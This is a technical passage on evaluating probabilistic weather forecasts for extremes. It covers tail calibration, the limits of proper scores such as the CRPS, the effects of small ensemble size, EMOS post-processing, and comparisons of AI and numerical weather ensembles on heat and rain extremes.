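R_t(u) = (number of exceedances with z ≤ u) / (sum of the exceedance probabilities).

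The combined ratio R_t(u) is the occurrence ratio multiplied by the share of excess PIT values up to u. A forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated, or tail calibrated for short, if R_t(u) approaches u for every u between 0 and 1. At u = 1, the combined ratio equals the occurrence ratio.

No dataset reaches the limit in this definition. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the same two conditions at a fixed threshold. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses the occurrence ratio and the excess PIT values to evaluate weather forecasts. A result at a fixed threshold may not hold at a higher one.

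### Why both parts are needed

A forecast can get the severity of exceedances exactly right while getting their frequency badly wrong. Suppose the true chances of passing 50 mm and 80 mm are 10% and 2%, and a forecast halves both to 5% and 1%. Under both the true and the forecast probabilities, a fifth of the exceedances of 50 mm also pass 80 mm. If the forecast halves the chance of passing every threshold from 50 mm up, its excess PIT values are spread evenly, even though exceedances happen twice as often as forecast.

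Allen and colleagues invented the "misinformed forecaster" to illustrate the opposite failure. A storm's rainfall Y, in centimetres, follows an exponential distribution with rate Δ, so the chance of more than t centimetres is e^(−Δt) and the average is 1/Δ. A small Δ therefore means a dangerous storm. The rate varies between storms according to a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and here has mean 1 and variance 1/4. The misinformed forecaster uses the right formula but draws his own Δ from the same gamma distribution, independently of the storm's actual rate.

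His exceedance probabilities are correct on average over many storms, and the occurrence ratio is 1 at every threshold. But nearly all the storms that exceed 20 cm have a small Δ, and he doesn't know which storms have one. They exceed the threshold by 8 cm on average, while his forecasts for them give a mean excess of 1.3 cm. Only about 14% of the excess PIT values are below 0.5, when half should be, and this share falls to zero as the threshold rises.

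### What ordinary calibration implies for the tail

Under some technical conditions, an auto-calibrated forecast is also tail calibrated. Among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. They therefore exceed any threshold as often as forecast, and the outcomes above the threshold are distributed as forecast. Since this holds at every threshold, it also holds in the limit as the threshold increases.

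Probabilistic calibration does not guarantee calibration at rare thresholds. The unfocused forecaster, who issues uniform distributions, is probabilistically calibrated but fails both requirements. His occurrence ratio falls to zero. Of his excess PIT values above 0.9 °C, the half that come from the warmer forecast are all below 0.1, because that forecast allows for temperatures up to 2 °C. Marginal calibration is not enough either, since the misinformed forecaster is marginally calibrated and also fails.

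Tail calibration also doesn't show whether a forecast is reliable for ordinary outcomes, so that has to be checked separately. Allen and colleagues give the example of a forecast that is exactly right above a threshold that 3.9% of outcomes exceed, but rules out any value below 1, where 59% of outcomes fall.

Tail calibration can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for high thresholds are equally likely to be 1.5 times or 0.5 times the true value. His average is right. If the outcome is exponential and the error comes from shifting the whole distribution up or down, severity is right too, because an exponential tail has the same shape above any threshold. He is tail calibrated even though none of his probabilities for high thresholds is correct. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*,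 distinguish this weak form of occurrence calibration from a stronger one, threshold calibration at the chosen threshold, which he would fail. An occurrence ratio of 1 at a high threshold is therefore better evidence when there are also enough events to draw a reliability diagram.

### The extremist forecaster

A simple error can look mild at common thresholds and severe at rare ones. The "extremist forecaster" sees the same storms as before and knows each storm's Δ, but he uses the rate Δ/1.4, so he expects each storm to bring 40% more rain than its true mean.

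The true chance of exceeding t over all storms is (1 + t/4)^(−4), and the forecaster's average probability is (1 + t/5.6)^(−4), so his occurrence ratio is ((1 + t/5.6)/(1 + t/4))^4.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it | Average forecast | Occurrence ratio | Combined ratio at u = 0.5 (target 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 41% | 52% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 5 cm | 3.9% | 7.8% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 20 cm | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.34 | 0.21 |

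As t increases further, the occurrence ratio approaches 1/1.4⁴, or 0.26. His probabilities are about a quarter too high for an event that happens in two storms out of five, and three times too high for one that happens in fewer than one in a thousand. His method is the same at both thresholds, so a constant error of scale can make the occurrence ratio fall as the threshold rises. A falling ratio, like that of WeatherNext 2 with EMOS in the heat-record data, is therefore not enough to show that a model has special trouble with extremes.

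The ratio levels off above zero because storms with a small Δ, for which the forecaster's error matters less, make up more and more of the exceedances as the threshold rises. For a storm with a Δ of 0.25, the chance of passing 5 cm is 29% and he gives 41%, a ratio of about 0.7. When Δ is 1, the chance is 0.7% and he gives 2.8%, a ratio of 0.24, and by 20 cm the ratio is 0.003. If every storm had the same Δ, the ratio would fall to zero as the threshold rose.

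The extremist's severity error, by contrast, is the same at every threshold. The share of excess PIT values up to u is 1 − (1 − u)^1.4, so 62% of them are below 0.5 whether the threshold is 1 cm or 20 cm. At 1 cm, this error nearly cancels the shortage of events, and the combined ratio at u = 0.5 is 0.79 × 0.62 = 0.49, close to the target of 0.5. Wessel and colleagues prefer to multiply the occurrence ratio by the u-quantile of the excess PIT values. For the extremist at 1 cm, that gives 0.79 × 0.39 = 0.31 against the same target, so the two errors add up. With either version, it seems safest to show occurrence and severity separately too.

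The example has two other forecasters. The ideal forecaster uses the correct Δ for each storm, and the climatological forecaster ignores Δ and always gives the long-run chance, which is 3.9% for exceeding 5 cm. Both are auto-calibrated and therefore tail calibrated, although the ideal forecaster would give 29% for a storm with a Δ of 0.25 and less than 0.1% for one with a Δ of 1.6. Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, does not measure how useful a forecast is. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by information that was available in advance and repeating the check in each group. When the cases are grouped by Δ, the climatological forecasts fail and the ideal ones still pass. Real forecasts could be grouped by season or type of weather, but each group would then contain fewer extreme events.

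The severity condition is closely linked to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values. For most distributions in common use, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the excess is greater than x is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail thins out. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, ξ = 0 an exponential one and a negative ξ an upper limit. Allen and colleagues prove that if the forecasts' own excesses also approach such a distribution, with the same scale for all forecasts, and the occurrence ratio approaches 1, then tail calibration amounts to having the right shape and scale. The storm example shows why the condition on the scale matters. Rainfall over all storms has ξ = 1/4, while every ideal forecast is exponential,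 with ξ = 0. Someone who compared the shape of the pooled data with the shape of single forecasts would wrongly reject these ideal forecasts.

### Why average scores miss the tail

Researchers usually rank forecasts by a proper score, which means a score whose expected value is best when the forecast is the true distribution. The Brier score is proper for a single threshold. For whole distributions, the most common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds:

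CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast with the wrong tail can come as close as one likes to the expected score of the true distribution. This holds for every proper score with finite expected values, as long as a distribution with a heavier tail than the truth is among the possible forecasts. The proof is short. Take the true distribution G and a distribution H with a heavier tail, and mix them: F = λH + (1 − λ)G. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes follow G. Because the score is proper,

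S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The term in square brackets doesn't depend on λ, so the difference shrinks to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, the heavier tail of H eventually dominates the mixture, and the ratio of the forecast to the true exceedance probability grows without limit.

A score can change very little even when the forecast probabilities of rare events are far too high. Suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1, and the forecast is a mixture of 99% that distribution and 1% the climatological distribution from the storm example. The expected CRPS rises only from 0.5 to 0.5000013, but the forecast exceedance probability is 2.5 times too high at a threshold of 10, 65 times too high at 15 and about 3,700 times too high at 20.

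With a million independent cases, the difference in average CRPS would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, too little to distinguish the two forecasts. Counting exceedances of 10 would distinguish them, because about 45 would occur when the forecast implied 112. Neither method would help at a threshold of 20, which the true distribution exceeds only once in almost 500 million cases.

Two forecasts can also have the same expected score but err in opposite directions. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) derived the expected CRPS for generalized Pareto forecasts that multiply both the true scale and the true shape by a factor *a*. With a true scale of 1 and shape of 0.1, forecasts with *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.63 both score about 0.68, while the true distribution scores 0.58. The true probability of exceeding a threshold of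 5 is 1.7%, but the first forecast gives 0.03% and the second gives 8%.

Allen and colleagues show that using many scores at once doesn't solve the problem. A collection of proper scores could in principle keep every forecast whose tail is too heavy at least a fixed distance from the truth. But some scores in such a collection would give an arbitrarily large penalty to any forecast whose tail is too light, however small the mistake. Because real forecasts are always somewhat wrong, the collection would need to rank wrong forecasts, but it could only distinguish a correct forecast from a wrong one.

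The theorem is about the limit and is easy to overinterpret. Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that the true shape parameter ξ of a heavy tail cannot be the unique best forecast under any score. This is because a mixture of two distributions takes on the heavier of their tails, however small that component's share, so ξ can jump when the distribution has hardly changed. They note, however, that such parameters are often used only to estimate something less extreme, such as a level exceeded with 1% probability. A score can assess forecasts of that level, given enough data.

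### What the threshold-weighted CRPS can still do

The threshold-weighted CRPS leaves out all thresholds below a chosen value t:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ from t to ∞ of (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The score includes every case, and when the outcome stays below t, it equals the integral of (1 − F(x))² above t, which penalizes a forecaster who gave high probabilities to extremes that didn't occur. The score remains proper, but the theorem also applies to it. For the mixture with 1% of a heavier tail, scoring only thresholds above 8 raises the relative difference from the truth from 0.0003% to 0.008%, which is still negligible.

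It works well for comparing imperfect forecasts over a range of thresholds that someone cares about. The table gives expected scores for the storm forecasters and for a second extremist who uses Δ/1.5, the version Taillardat and colleagues studied.

| Thresholds included | Ideal | Extremist, factor 1.4 | Extremist, factor 1.5 | Climatological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.667 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.762 |
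| Above 5 cm | 0.1015 | 0.1101 | 0.1152 | 0.1151 |
| Above 20 cm | 0.00567 | 0.00613 | 0.00642 | 0.00617 |

The ideal forecaster scores best in every row, although he and the climatological forecaster are both tail calibrated. The score therefore depends on knowing which storms are dangerous, while the tail calibration check doesn't measure this knowledge unless one sorts the cases. This knowledge improves the score enough that the extremist with a factor of 1.4 does better than the climatological forecaster above 5 cm, even though the extremist's probabilities of exceeding 5 cm are on average twice as high as they should be.

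The extremist forecaster with a factor of 1.5 wins when all thresholds are scored together, ties at 5 cm and loses at 20 cm. Taillardat and colleagues found that this ranking reverses at about the 96th percentile, and they warn that forecasters could choose the threshold that makes their method look best. Evaluators should therefore fix the threshold before they see the scores.

The extremist's errors are easy to correct. When he gives a probability p, at any threshold, the true probability is p^1.4, so 50% should become 38%, 10% should become 4% and 1% should become 0.16%. With this correction, his forecasts match the ideal forecaster's. A poor occurrence ratio may thus be a reason to correct a miscalibrated but informative forecast rather than reject it.

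With real data the right correction is unknown, so Shahroudi and Kull estimate it from past forecasts for one threshold fixed in advance. They fit one curve that corrects the exceedance probabilities and a second that evens out the excess PIT values, then combine the results into a new distribution that keeps the relative probabilities below the threshold unchanged. The second curve can use only the cases that exceeded the threshold, so it becomes uncertain for rare events. On eight standard datasets, the method improved calibration at the chosen threshold overall, but with some losses in proper scores and in calibration across the whole distribution.

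Wessel and colleagues tried to train models of British wind speeds to be tail calibrated. None of their models, whether simple statistical models or flexible neural networks, was tail calibrated when trained in the usual way. Training on a weighted score such as the threshold-weighted CRPS doesn't guarantee tail calibration either, because the score can improve when forecasts become more informative, even if they stay miscalibrated. Adding a direct penalty for tail miscalibration made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but worsened calibration for ordinary winds.

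## Simulations of the distortion caused by small ensembles

An ensemble's exceedance probability is the share p of its m members that are above the threshold. It is an estimate of π, the share that an infinite number of members would give. The two differ by chance, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often don't give five heads. This chance error is enough to make a perfectly calibrated system look overconfident on a reliability diagram.

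Suppose the weather is unsettled on a tenth of days, and heavy rain has a 10% chance on those days and no chance on others. A perfect ensemble of ten members will have no wet member on 35% of the unsettled days, one on 39% and two or more on 26%. The number of wet members on an unsettled day is due to chance alone, so heavy rain follows forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% equally often, 10% of the time. The points for 20% and 30% therefore lie well below the diagonal. The point for 0% lies slightly above it, at 0.4%, because that group includes the unsettled days on which every member was dry.

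The errors average out over all days, but not within a group of days with the same forecast. On many days with a high forecast, too many members happened to exceed the threshold, and on many days with a low forecast, too few did. This problem doesn't affect the occurrence ratio, which uses the sum of all the forecasts. Its expected value is 1 for a calibrated ensemble of any size.

### Removing members from a perfect ensemble

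Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, isolated this effect with 200,000 synthetic cases that were calibrated by construction. For each case, they drew a mean and a variance at random, then drew both the ensemble members and the outcome from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. The event was a value above 0.7, which has a base rate of about 25%. With so many cases, chance variation in the outcomes could hardly affect the result.

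The simulations used ensembles of 11 to 250 members. The average forecast was correct at every size, but the reliability curve was flatter with fewer members. The simulation settings imply a slope of about 0.8 with 250 members, 0.46 with 51 and 0.15 with 11, where the diagonal has a slope of 1. The measured slopes closely matched the theory, and a strongly skewed distribution led to the same conclusions as the normal one.

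Richardson (2001) had already shown, in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, that a small sample from a perfectly reliable distribution tilts the diagram clockwise, and he warned that an ensemble of about ten members should not be expected to give reliable probabilities. His formulas describe the whole curve, but they require an assumption about how π is distributed across cases. Spaeth and Roberts calculate only the slope, which can be done from the ensemble alone.

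### The slope to expect

The slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes o (1 or 0) against the forecasts p is Cov(o, p)/Var(p). In a calibrated system, the outcome is related to the forecast only through π, so the covariance is equal to Var(π). The variance of the forecasts is larger, because it also contains the sampling noise. For a given π, the noise has variance π(1 − π)/m, as in any count of independent yes-or-no draws. The expected slope is therefore

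slope = Var(π) / (Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)]/m).

Nobody knows π for real forecasts, but the members themselves show how large the noise is. On average, p(1 − p) is slightly smaller than π(1 − π), by a factor of (m − 1)/m. Correcting for this gives p(1 − p)/(m − 1) as an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, and

slope = 1 − E[p(1 − p)/(m − 1)] / Var(p).

This formula, which uses no observations, gives the slope the same forecasts would have if they were calibrated. A line with this slope through the average forecast is a fairer standard than the diagonal.

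When π is known, the first formula gives the slope directly. If π is 50% on a fifth of days and zero otherwise, Var(π) is 0.04 and the noise variance with ten members is 0.005, so the slope is 0.04/0.045 = 0.89. In the heavy-rain example, both variances are 0.0009 and the slope is 0.50. The table adds two cases that separate the effect of rarity from the effect of how much π varies.

| True probability π | Base rate | Slope, 10 members | Slope, 50 members |
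|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on a fifth of days, otherwise 0 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 10% on a tenth of days, otherwise 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 50% on one day in 50, otherwise 0 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 45% on half of days, 55% on the rest | 50% | 0.09 | 0.34 |

In the first two rows the distortion is greater for the rarer event, but in general it depends on how much π varies relative to the noise, not on rarity itself. The slope is only slightly reduced for an event with a base rate of 1% if the forecasts can narrow it down to a few days with a 50% chance. It falls almost to zero for an event that happens half the time if the event's probability hardly changes from day to day. Rare events often have low slopes because their probability may rise only to a few percent even on the most dangerous days. If π were 1% on a tenth of days and zero otherwise, a slope of 0.9 would require about 990 members.

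A straight line can also describe the curve poorly. In the first row, the observed frequency is 50% after every forecast above zero, whether it was 10% or 90%. The slope of 0.89 mostly reflects the difference between days with a forecast of 0% and all other days.

If the 1,000 rain forecasts of 2%, 20% and 60% in the earlier example came from a 50-member ensemble, the expected slope under the formula would be 0.92. The fitted slope is 0.96, so the forecasts look slightly overconfident compared with the diagonal but slightly underconfident compared with a line of slope 0.92. With only 42 wet days, the chance error in the fitted slope is about 0.15, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

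### Forecasts four weeks ahead

Spaeth and Roberts applied the formula to ECMWF forecasts of weekly mean temperature four weeks ahead. They used re-forecasts, which are runs of the current model for past dates. These had 1,220 start dates from January to April in 2005–2024, with ten members each. They divided temperatures into a lower, middle and upper third for each date and compared the forecast probabilities with what happened.

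The slope was 0.592 for the upper third and 0.128 for the middle third. The expected slopes for a calibrated ten-member ensemble were 0.586 and 0.128, so the small number of members explains practically all of the flattening, even for the middle third, where the slope alone would suggest a nearly useless forecast. The middle third has a lower slope because a shift towards warm or cold weather mainly moves probability between the outer thirds. The probability of the middle third stays close to 33%, and most of its variation is noise.

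In a smaller set of re-forecasts, with 20 start dates and 100 members, the slope for the middle third rose to about 0.70. With ten members, 90% of the forecasts had been between 10% and 60%, but the observed frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. With 100 members, the forecasts ranged from 19% to 41% and the frequencies from 23% to 36%. The larger ensemble's probabilities varied less, but the differences between them corresponded more closely to differences in observed frequency.

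This is a problem for post-processing because ECMWF's re-forecasts have 11 members, while its real-time forecasts for the same range have 101. A correction learned from the re-forecasts would treat much of the variation in the real-time probabilities as noise and pull them too far towards the base rate.

Agreement with the expected slope is also weaker evidence of calibration when the ensemble is small, because noise flattens the curves of both good and bad systems and makes them harder to tell apart. It can also offset a model's error. A model that responds too weakly to a predictable signal, such as El Niño, produces a curve that is too steep, and the noise in a small ensemble can flatten it to the diagonal. A ten-member ensemble with a slope of exactly 1 may therefore be miscalibrated.

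Pooling places and seasons makes π vary more and brings the slope closer to 1, but much of that variation comes from differences in climate, the source of false skill that Hamill and Juras described. Spaeth and Roberts recommend estimating the slope separately for each place and season and then averaging the estimates, although each estimate then has fewer cases and more chance error.

### Probabilities between 0 and 2%

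With 50 members, the lowest nonzero forecast is 2%. If the true probability is 0.5%, a perfect ensemble forecasts 0% about 78% of the time and 2% or more otherwise. These forecasts average 0.5%, but no single forecast can equal it. If the true probability is 0.1%, the forecast is 0% about 95% of the time. A 0% forecast from 50 members is therefore consistent with a true probability anywhere from zero to a few percent.

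This matters most to people for whom protection is cheap compared with the possible loss. Suppose someone should act whenever the chance of a flood is at least 1%. On days when the true chance is 2%, a 50-member ensemble has no flooded member 36% of the time, so this person would wrongly do nothing. With 100 members, this falls to 13%. Richardson found that increasing the ensemble from 50 to 100 members can benefit such users considerably when an extreme event is hard to predict, even though the Brier skill score hardly changes.

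Other scores can be just as insensitive. Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, notes that the Brier score, the CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS of a calibrated ensemble with m members are all 1 + 1/m times their value for an infinite ensemble. At any threshold, 50 members are therefore only 2% worse than infinitely many. But when he scored estimates of the 98th percentile of a normal distribution, 50 members were 7% worse. In tests of AI forecasts several weeks ahead, *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) likewise found that adding members kept improving the probabilities of rare events after the average scores had levelled off.

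### Fair scores

A difference of 2% can still decide a close comparison, and for rare events it can be large relative to the skill. *On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) gives the expected Brier score for m independent members as the score for an infinite ensemble plus E[π(1 − π)]/m. In the heavy-rain example, an infinite ensemble scores 0.0090 and a constant forecast of the 1% base rate scores 0.0099. A ten-member ensemble also scores 0.0099, so its measured skill is zero even though the model is perfect. The skill is 0.07 with 50 members and 0.09 with infinitely many.

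The fair Brier score subtracts the estimated noise from each forecast's score:

fair Brier score = (p − o)² − p(1 − p)/(m − 1).

If one of ten members exceeds the threshold and the event doesn't happen, the ordinary score is 0.01, the correction is 0.09/9 = 0.01 and the fair score is 0. Averaged over many cases, the fair score estimates the score an infinite ensemble from the same model would have received, whether or not the model is calibrated. It can't be calculated for a single run, because the correction divides by m − 1, which is then zero, and one run contains no information about sampling noise.

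Ferro later used the word "fair" for scores that reward ensembles whose members behave as if they came from the same distribution as the outcome. The ordinary Brier score, for which lower is better, does not always do this. ECMWF's *Ensemble verification and extreme events* gives the example of 50 members and an event that occurs 1% of the time. If nothing else is known about the event, each member of such an ensemble has a 1% chance of forecasting it. The ensemble's expected Brier score is then 0.0101, slightly worse than the 0.0100 for an ensemble that never forecasts the event. The fair score reverses the order, with 0.0099 for the first ensemble and 0.0100 for the second.

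Some researchers deliberately keep the ordinary score. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather ensemble of the same name, scores the finite ensemble's probabilities as issued and rejects estimating the score of an infinite ensemble. This is reasonable if the question is which set of published probabilities was better, since nobody receives an infinite ensemble. The fair score is the right choice for finding out which model is better, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare ensembles of 50 to 64 members. The choice matters little at those sizes, because having 64 members instead of 50 would improve the ordinary score by only 0.4% if both ensembles were calibrated.

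The correction assumes that the members are independent draws given the starting conditions. Post-processing can break this assumption, for example by adjusting every member according to the ensemble mean. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows that such a method can improve the fair CRPS by making the forecasts worse. For a perfectly calibrated ten-member ensemble in which the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather vary equally, his formulas imply that the best fair CRPS comes from increasing the members' distances from the mean by 23%, which makes the ensemble too wide. He found the same problem in a neural network that lets members exchange information, but not in one that processes each member separately.

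### What 7,424 members add

Forecasters can get probabilities below 2% either by fitting a smooth distribution to the members, as EMOS does, and relying on its tail, or by running far more members, which AI models have made practical. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used 29 separately trained versions of an AI model, with 256 different starting states each, to produce 7,424 forecasts from each day of June, July and August 2023. These were hindcasts, meaning forecasts run after the event from the information available at the start.

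The smallest probability above zero that an ensemble of 7,424 members can give is 0.013%. For temperature averaged over all land, its most extreme member was typically about four standard deviations from the ensemble mean, compared with about two for an ensemble of 50. Reaching five standard deviations would take around a million members.

In a heat forecast for a location near Shreveport, Louisiana, ten days ahead, 10 of 58 members were above the threshold, a probability of 17% with a 95% interval of 8.6% to 28%. In the full ensemble, 1,340 members were above it, a probability of 18% with an interval of 17.1% to 18.9%. These intervals cover only the sampling error in estimating the model's own probability, so adding members narrows them but does not correct any bias in the model.

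The CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS improved by less than about 5%. A score calculated only for cases in which extreme heat occurred improved by about 20%. Mahesh and colleagues point out that this score is not proper, because a model could improve it by forecasting too much heat. They argue that the improvement did not come from forecasting too much heat, since the proper scores and the reliability diagram were about as good as with 58 members.

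In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) used the same hindcasts to test fitting a distribution to a small ensemble, which takes less computing than running a huge one. For each place, they took the highest temperature each member reached over the summer in forecasts ten days ahead. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, the standard model for maxima, to the values from 58 members, extrapolated to the 99.9th percentile, and compared the result with the 99.9th percentile of all 7,424 members.

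The extrapolated values were on average almost 0.25 °C too cool, and in some places more than 1 °C too cool. Their 95% intervals were about 2.7 °C wide but contained the value from the full ensemble at only 91.7% of grid points. Extrapolation was therefore fairly accurate on average but too uncertain to be of much use for a particular place, and its intervals were still slightly too narrow.

Risser and colleagues also extrapolated from the 50-member IFS ensemble and found that the huge ensemble was clearly hotter over about 30% of land. However, the two ensembles differ in model as well as size. Even at similar sizes, the maxima from the two models were statistically indistinguishable over only 22% of land, rising to 97% after the difference in their means was removed. Comparing 58 with 7,424 members of the same AI model therefore gives better evidence about ensemble size.

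The share of heat extremes above every member was 5.8% for the IFS and 0.6% for the huge ensemble, but this comparison has the same weakness. Mahesh and colleagues also ran a stricter test that counted both hot and cold misses. Ten days ahead, slightly more than 1% of temperatures still fell outside the range of the 7,424 members. Fewer than 0.1% would have done so if the members and the outcome came from the same distribution, so most of the remaining misses must come from errors in the model or the data, which more members would not remove.

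## How a numerical ensemble behaves as the threshold rises

An ensemble's spread reflects only the errors that differ between its members. In forecasts of weather near the ground, the members share much of their error, so they tend to lie too close together, and the measured value falls outside their range too often.

One cause is that the members run on nearly the same model. If it has the wrong soil moisture or makes a valley too shallow, every member is wrong in the same direction. Another cause is that each member forecasts an average over a grid box many kilometres wide, while a station measures a single point. A thunderstorm can bring 30 mm to a gauge and an average of 5 mm to the box around it, so even members that forecast the box average perfectly would be far below the gauge reading. This mismatch matters most in the first days of a forecast, before the members have drifted apart.

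A constant lack of spread makes an ensemble underestimate exceedance probabilities by a larger factor at higher thresholds. Suppose the members follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the station differs from the grid box by an independent error of the same size. Temperatures at the station then vary around the ensemble mean with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 °C. The chance of a temperature more than 1 °C above the mean is 24%, but the ensemble gives 16%, so the occurrence ratio is 1.5. The ratio is 3.5 at 2 °C above the mean and 13 at 3 °C. Over many days, the ratio rises more slowly with the threshold, because most high temperatures come on days when the ensemble mean is also high.

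A bias can hide this. If the same ensemble is also 1 °C too warm, the ratio is 0.5 at 2 °C above the correct mean, 0.75 at 3 °C and 1.7 at 4 °C. The ratio equals 1 at some threshold between 3 and 4 °C, even though the forecast has two faults.

### How EMOS corrects an ensemble

EMOS replaces the members with one smooth distribution. For temperature, Wang and colleagues use a normal distribution with

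- mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)
- variance = c² + d² × (ensemble variance).

The numbers a and b correct the bias. The term c² adds variance for the errors that all members share, and d sets how strongly the forecast uncertainty varies with the ensemble's spread from day to day. A computer searches for the four values that would have given past forecasts the lowest average CRPS.

Suppose the ensemble has been 0.5 °C too cool, and the fit gives a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 1.5 and d = 1. On a day with an ensemble mean of 28 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the corrected forecast has a mean of 28.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.8 °C. A normal distribution fitted directly to the members gives a 2.3% chance of exceeding 30 °C and a chance of about one in 3.5 million of exceeding 33 °C. The correction raises these probabilities to 20% and 0.6%.

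Past forecasts can confirm the 20% probability fairly quickly. The 0.6% depends much more on the assumption that errors follow a normal curve far from its centre. The fit barely tests this assumption, because ordinary days dominate the average CRPS.

### One-day rain forecasts at 112 stations

Allen and colleagues tested how much the choice of distribution matters for rain. They compared 81,548 one-day forecasts from the 51-member IFS ensemble, covering 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with the stations' measurements. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier measurements across all stations. Those percentiles imply about 2,400, 800 and 400 exceedances, respectively.

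They compared four versions of the forecast:

- The raw ensemble, which gives a probability of 0% for any amount above its wettest member.
- A smoothed ensemble, which uses a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal) with the ensemble's mean as its location and the ensemble's standard deviation as its scale.
- EMOS with a logistic distribution.
- EMOS with a generalized extreme value distribution.

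The three smooth versions are censored at zero, so any probability below 0 mm counts as the probability of a dry day. Allen and colleagues fitted the location and scale of the two EMOS versions separately for each station, using 20 years of twice-weekly re-forecasts.

The raw ensemble was too narrow and, on average, too wet. It was also strongly miscalibrated in the tail, more so as the threshold rose. Smoothing improved calibration in the tail but seemed to worsen it overall. A likely reason is that the standard deviation of a logistic distribution is 1.81 times its scale parameter, so this way of smoothing also makes the forecast much wider.

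EMOS with the logistic distribution looked reliable in the usual check of all outcomes together, but its tail was much too light. Comparing two distributions that agree at 5 mm shows how this can happen. Both have a location parameter of zero, and the extreme value distribution has a shape parameter of 0.2, chosen here for illustration.

| Chance of more than | Logistic | Extreme value |
|---|---|---|
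| 5 mm | 10% | 10% |
| 10 mm | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 15 mm | 0.14% | 0.69% |
| 20 mm | 0.015% | 0.27% |

The logistic probability falls by a factor of about nine with each further 5 mm. The extreme value probability falls more slowly, by factors of 4.5, 3.2 and then 2.6 over the same steps. If the heavier extreme value tail is right, the logistic forecast gives about half the correct probability at 10 mm and about a fifth of it at 15 mm.

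The problem lies in the chosen curve, and Allen and colleagues note that adding ensemble members would not fix it, since even a climatological forecast has a calibrated tail.

EMOS with the extreme value distribution did much better in the tail and was also calibrated overall. But its average CRPS was about 1% worse than the logistic version's, so anyone choosing by CRPS would have picked the logistic version despite its unreliable tail.

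Besides testing the occurrence ratio, Allen and colleagues checked severity with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the excess PIT values depart from an even spread. At 10 and 15 mm, the raw, smoothed and logistic forecasts all had p-values of practically zero on both tests. The extreme value version had these:

| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for severity |
|---|---|---|
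| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At each of the three thresholds, one of the two values is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the version that passes the visual checks is not clearly calibrated at any of them.

However, the failures may be small. The severity test can detect a gap of about 3 percentage points between the observed and expected distributions when there are about 2,400 exceedances, but the gap has to be about 7 points when there are 400, so the good result at 15 mm is partly due to having fewer events. For occurrence, a p-value of 0.04 with 400 events corresponds to a ratio only about 10% away from 1. Dependence between neighbouring stations weakens the evidence further. The extreme value version is clearly the best of the four, but the data can't show whether it stays calibrated much above 15 mm.

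Allen and colleagues repeated the analysis using a high local percentile at each station as the threshold. The exceedance probabilities were then more reliable, but the severity forecasts still failed. In their appendix, they report this failure for "three" methods without naming them, so it is unclear whether the extreme value version was among them.

### Heat records and a correction that goes too far

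EMOS with a logistic distribution put too little probability in the tail for rain, while EMOS with a normal distribution put too much there for record heat. Wang and colleagues applied the normal-distribution version to three systems: the IFS ensemble, the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2 and the AI model Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather produces only one forecast at a time, so they measured its spread from successive forecasts for the same day.

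The forecasts covered 6,693 land cells on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, with ERA5 as the reference. Wang and colleagues refitted EMOS for every start date, using data from the target cell and its land neighbours for 60 earlier start dates. Each fit therefore had at most 540 cases, of which only about five would normally exceed the 99th percentile.

The table gives the results for one to seven days ahead, before and after EMOS, with the original ratios again inverted.

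| System | CRPS for temperature (°C) | Occurrence ratio for records | Brier score for records (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 1.023 → 0.815 | 0.92 → 0.36 | 28.2 → 30.0 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.964 → 0.687 | 2.70 → 0.51 | 25.0 → 23.8 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.163 → 0.796 | 1.49 → 0.34 | 29.7 → 29.7 |

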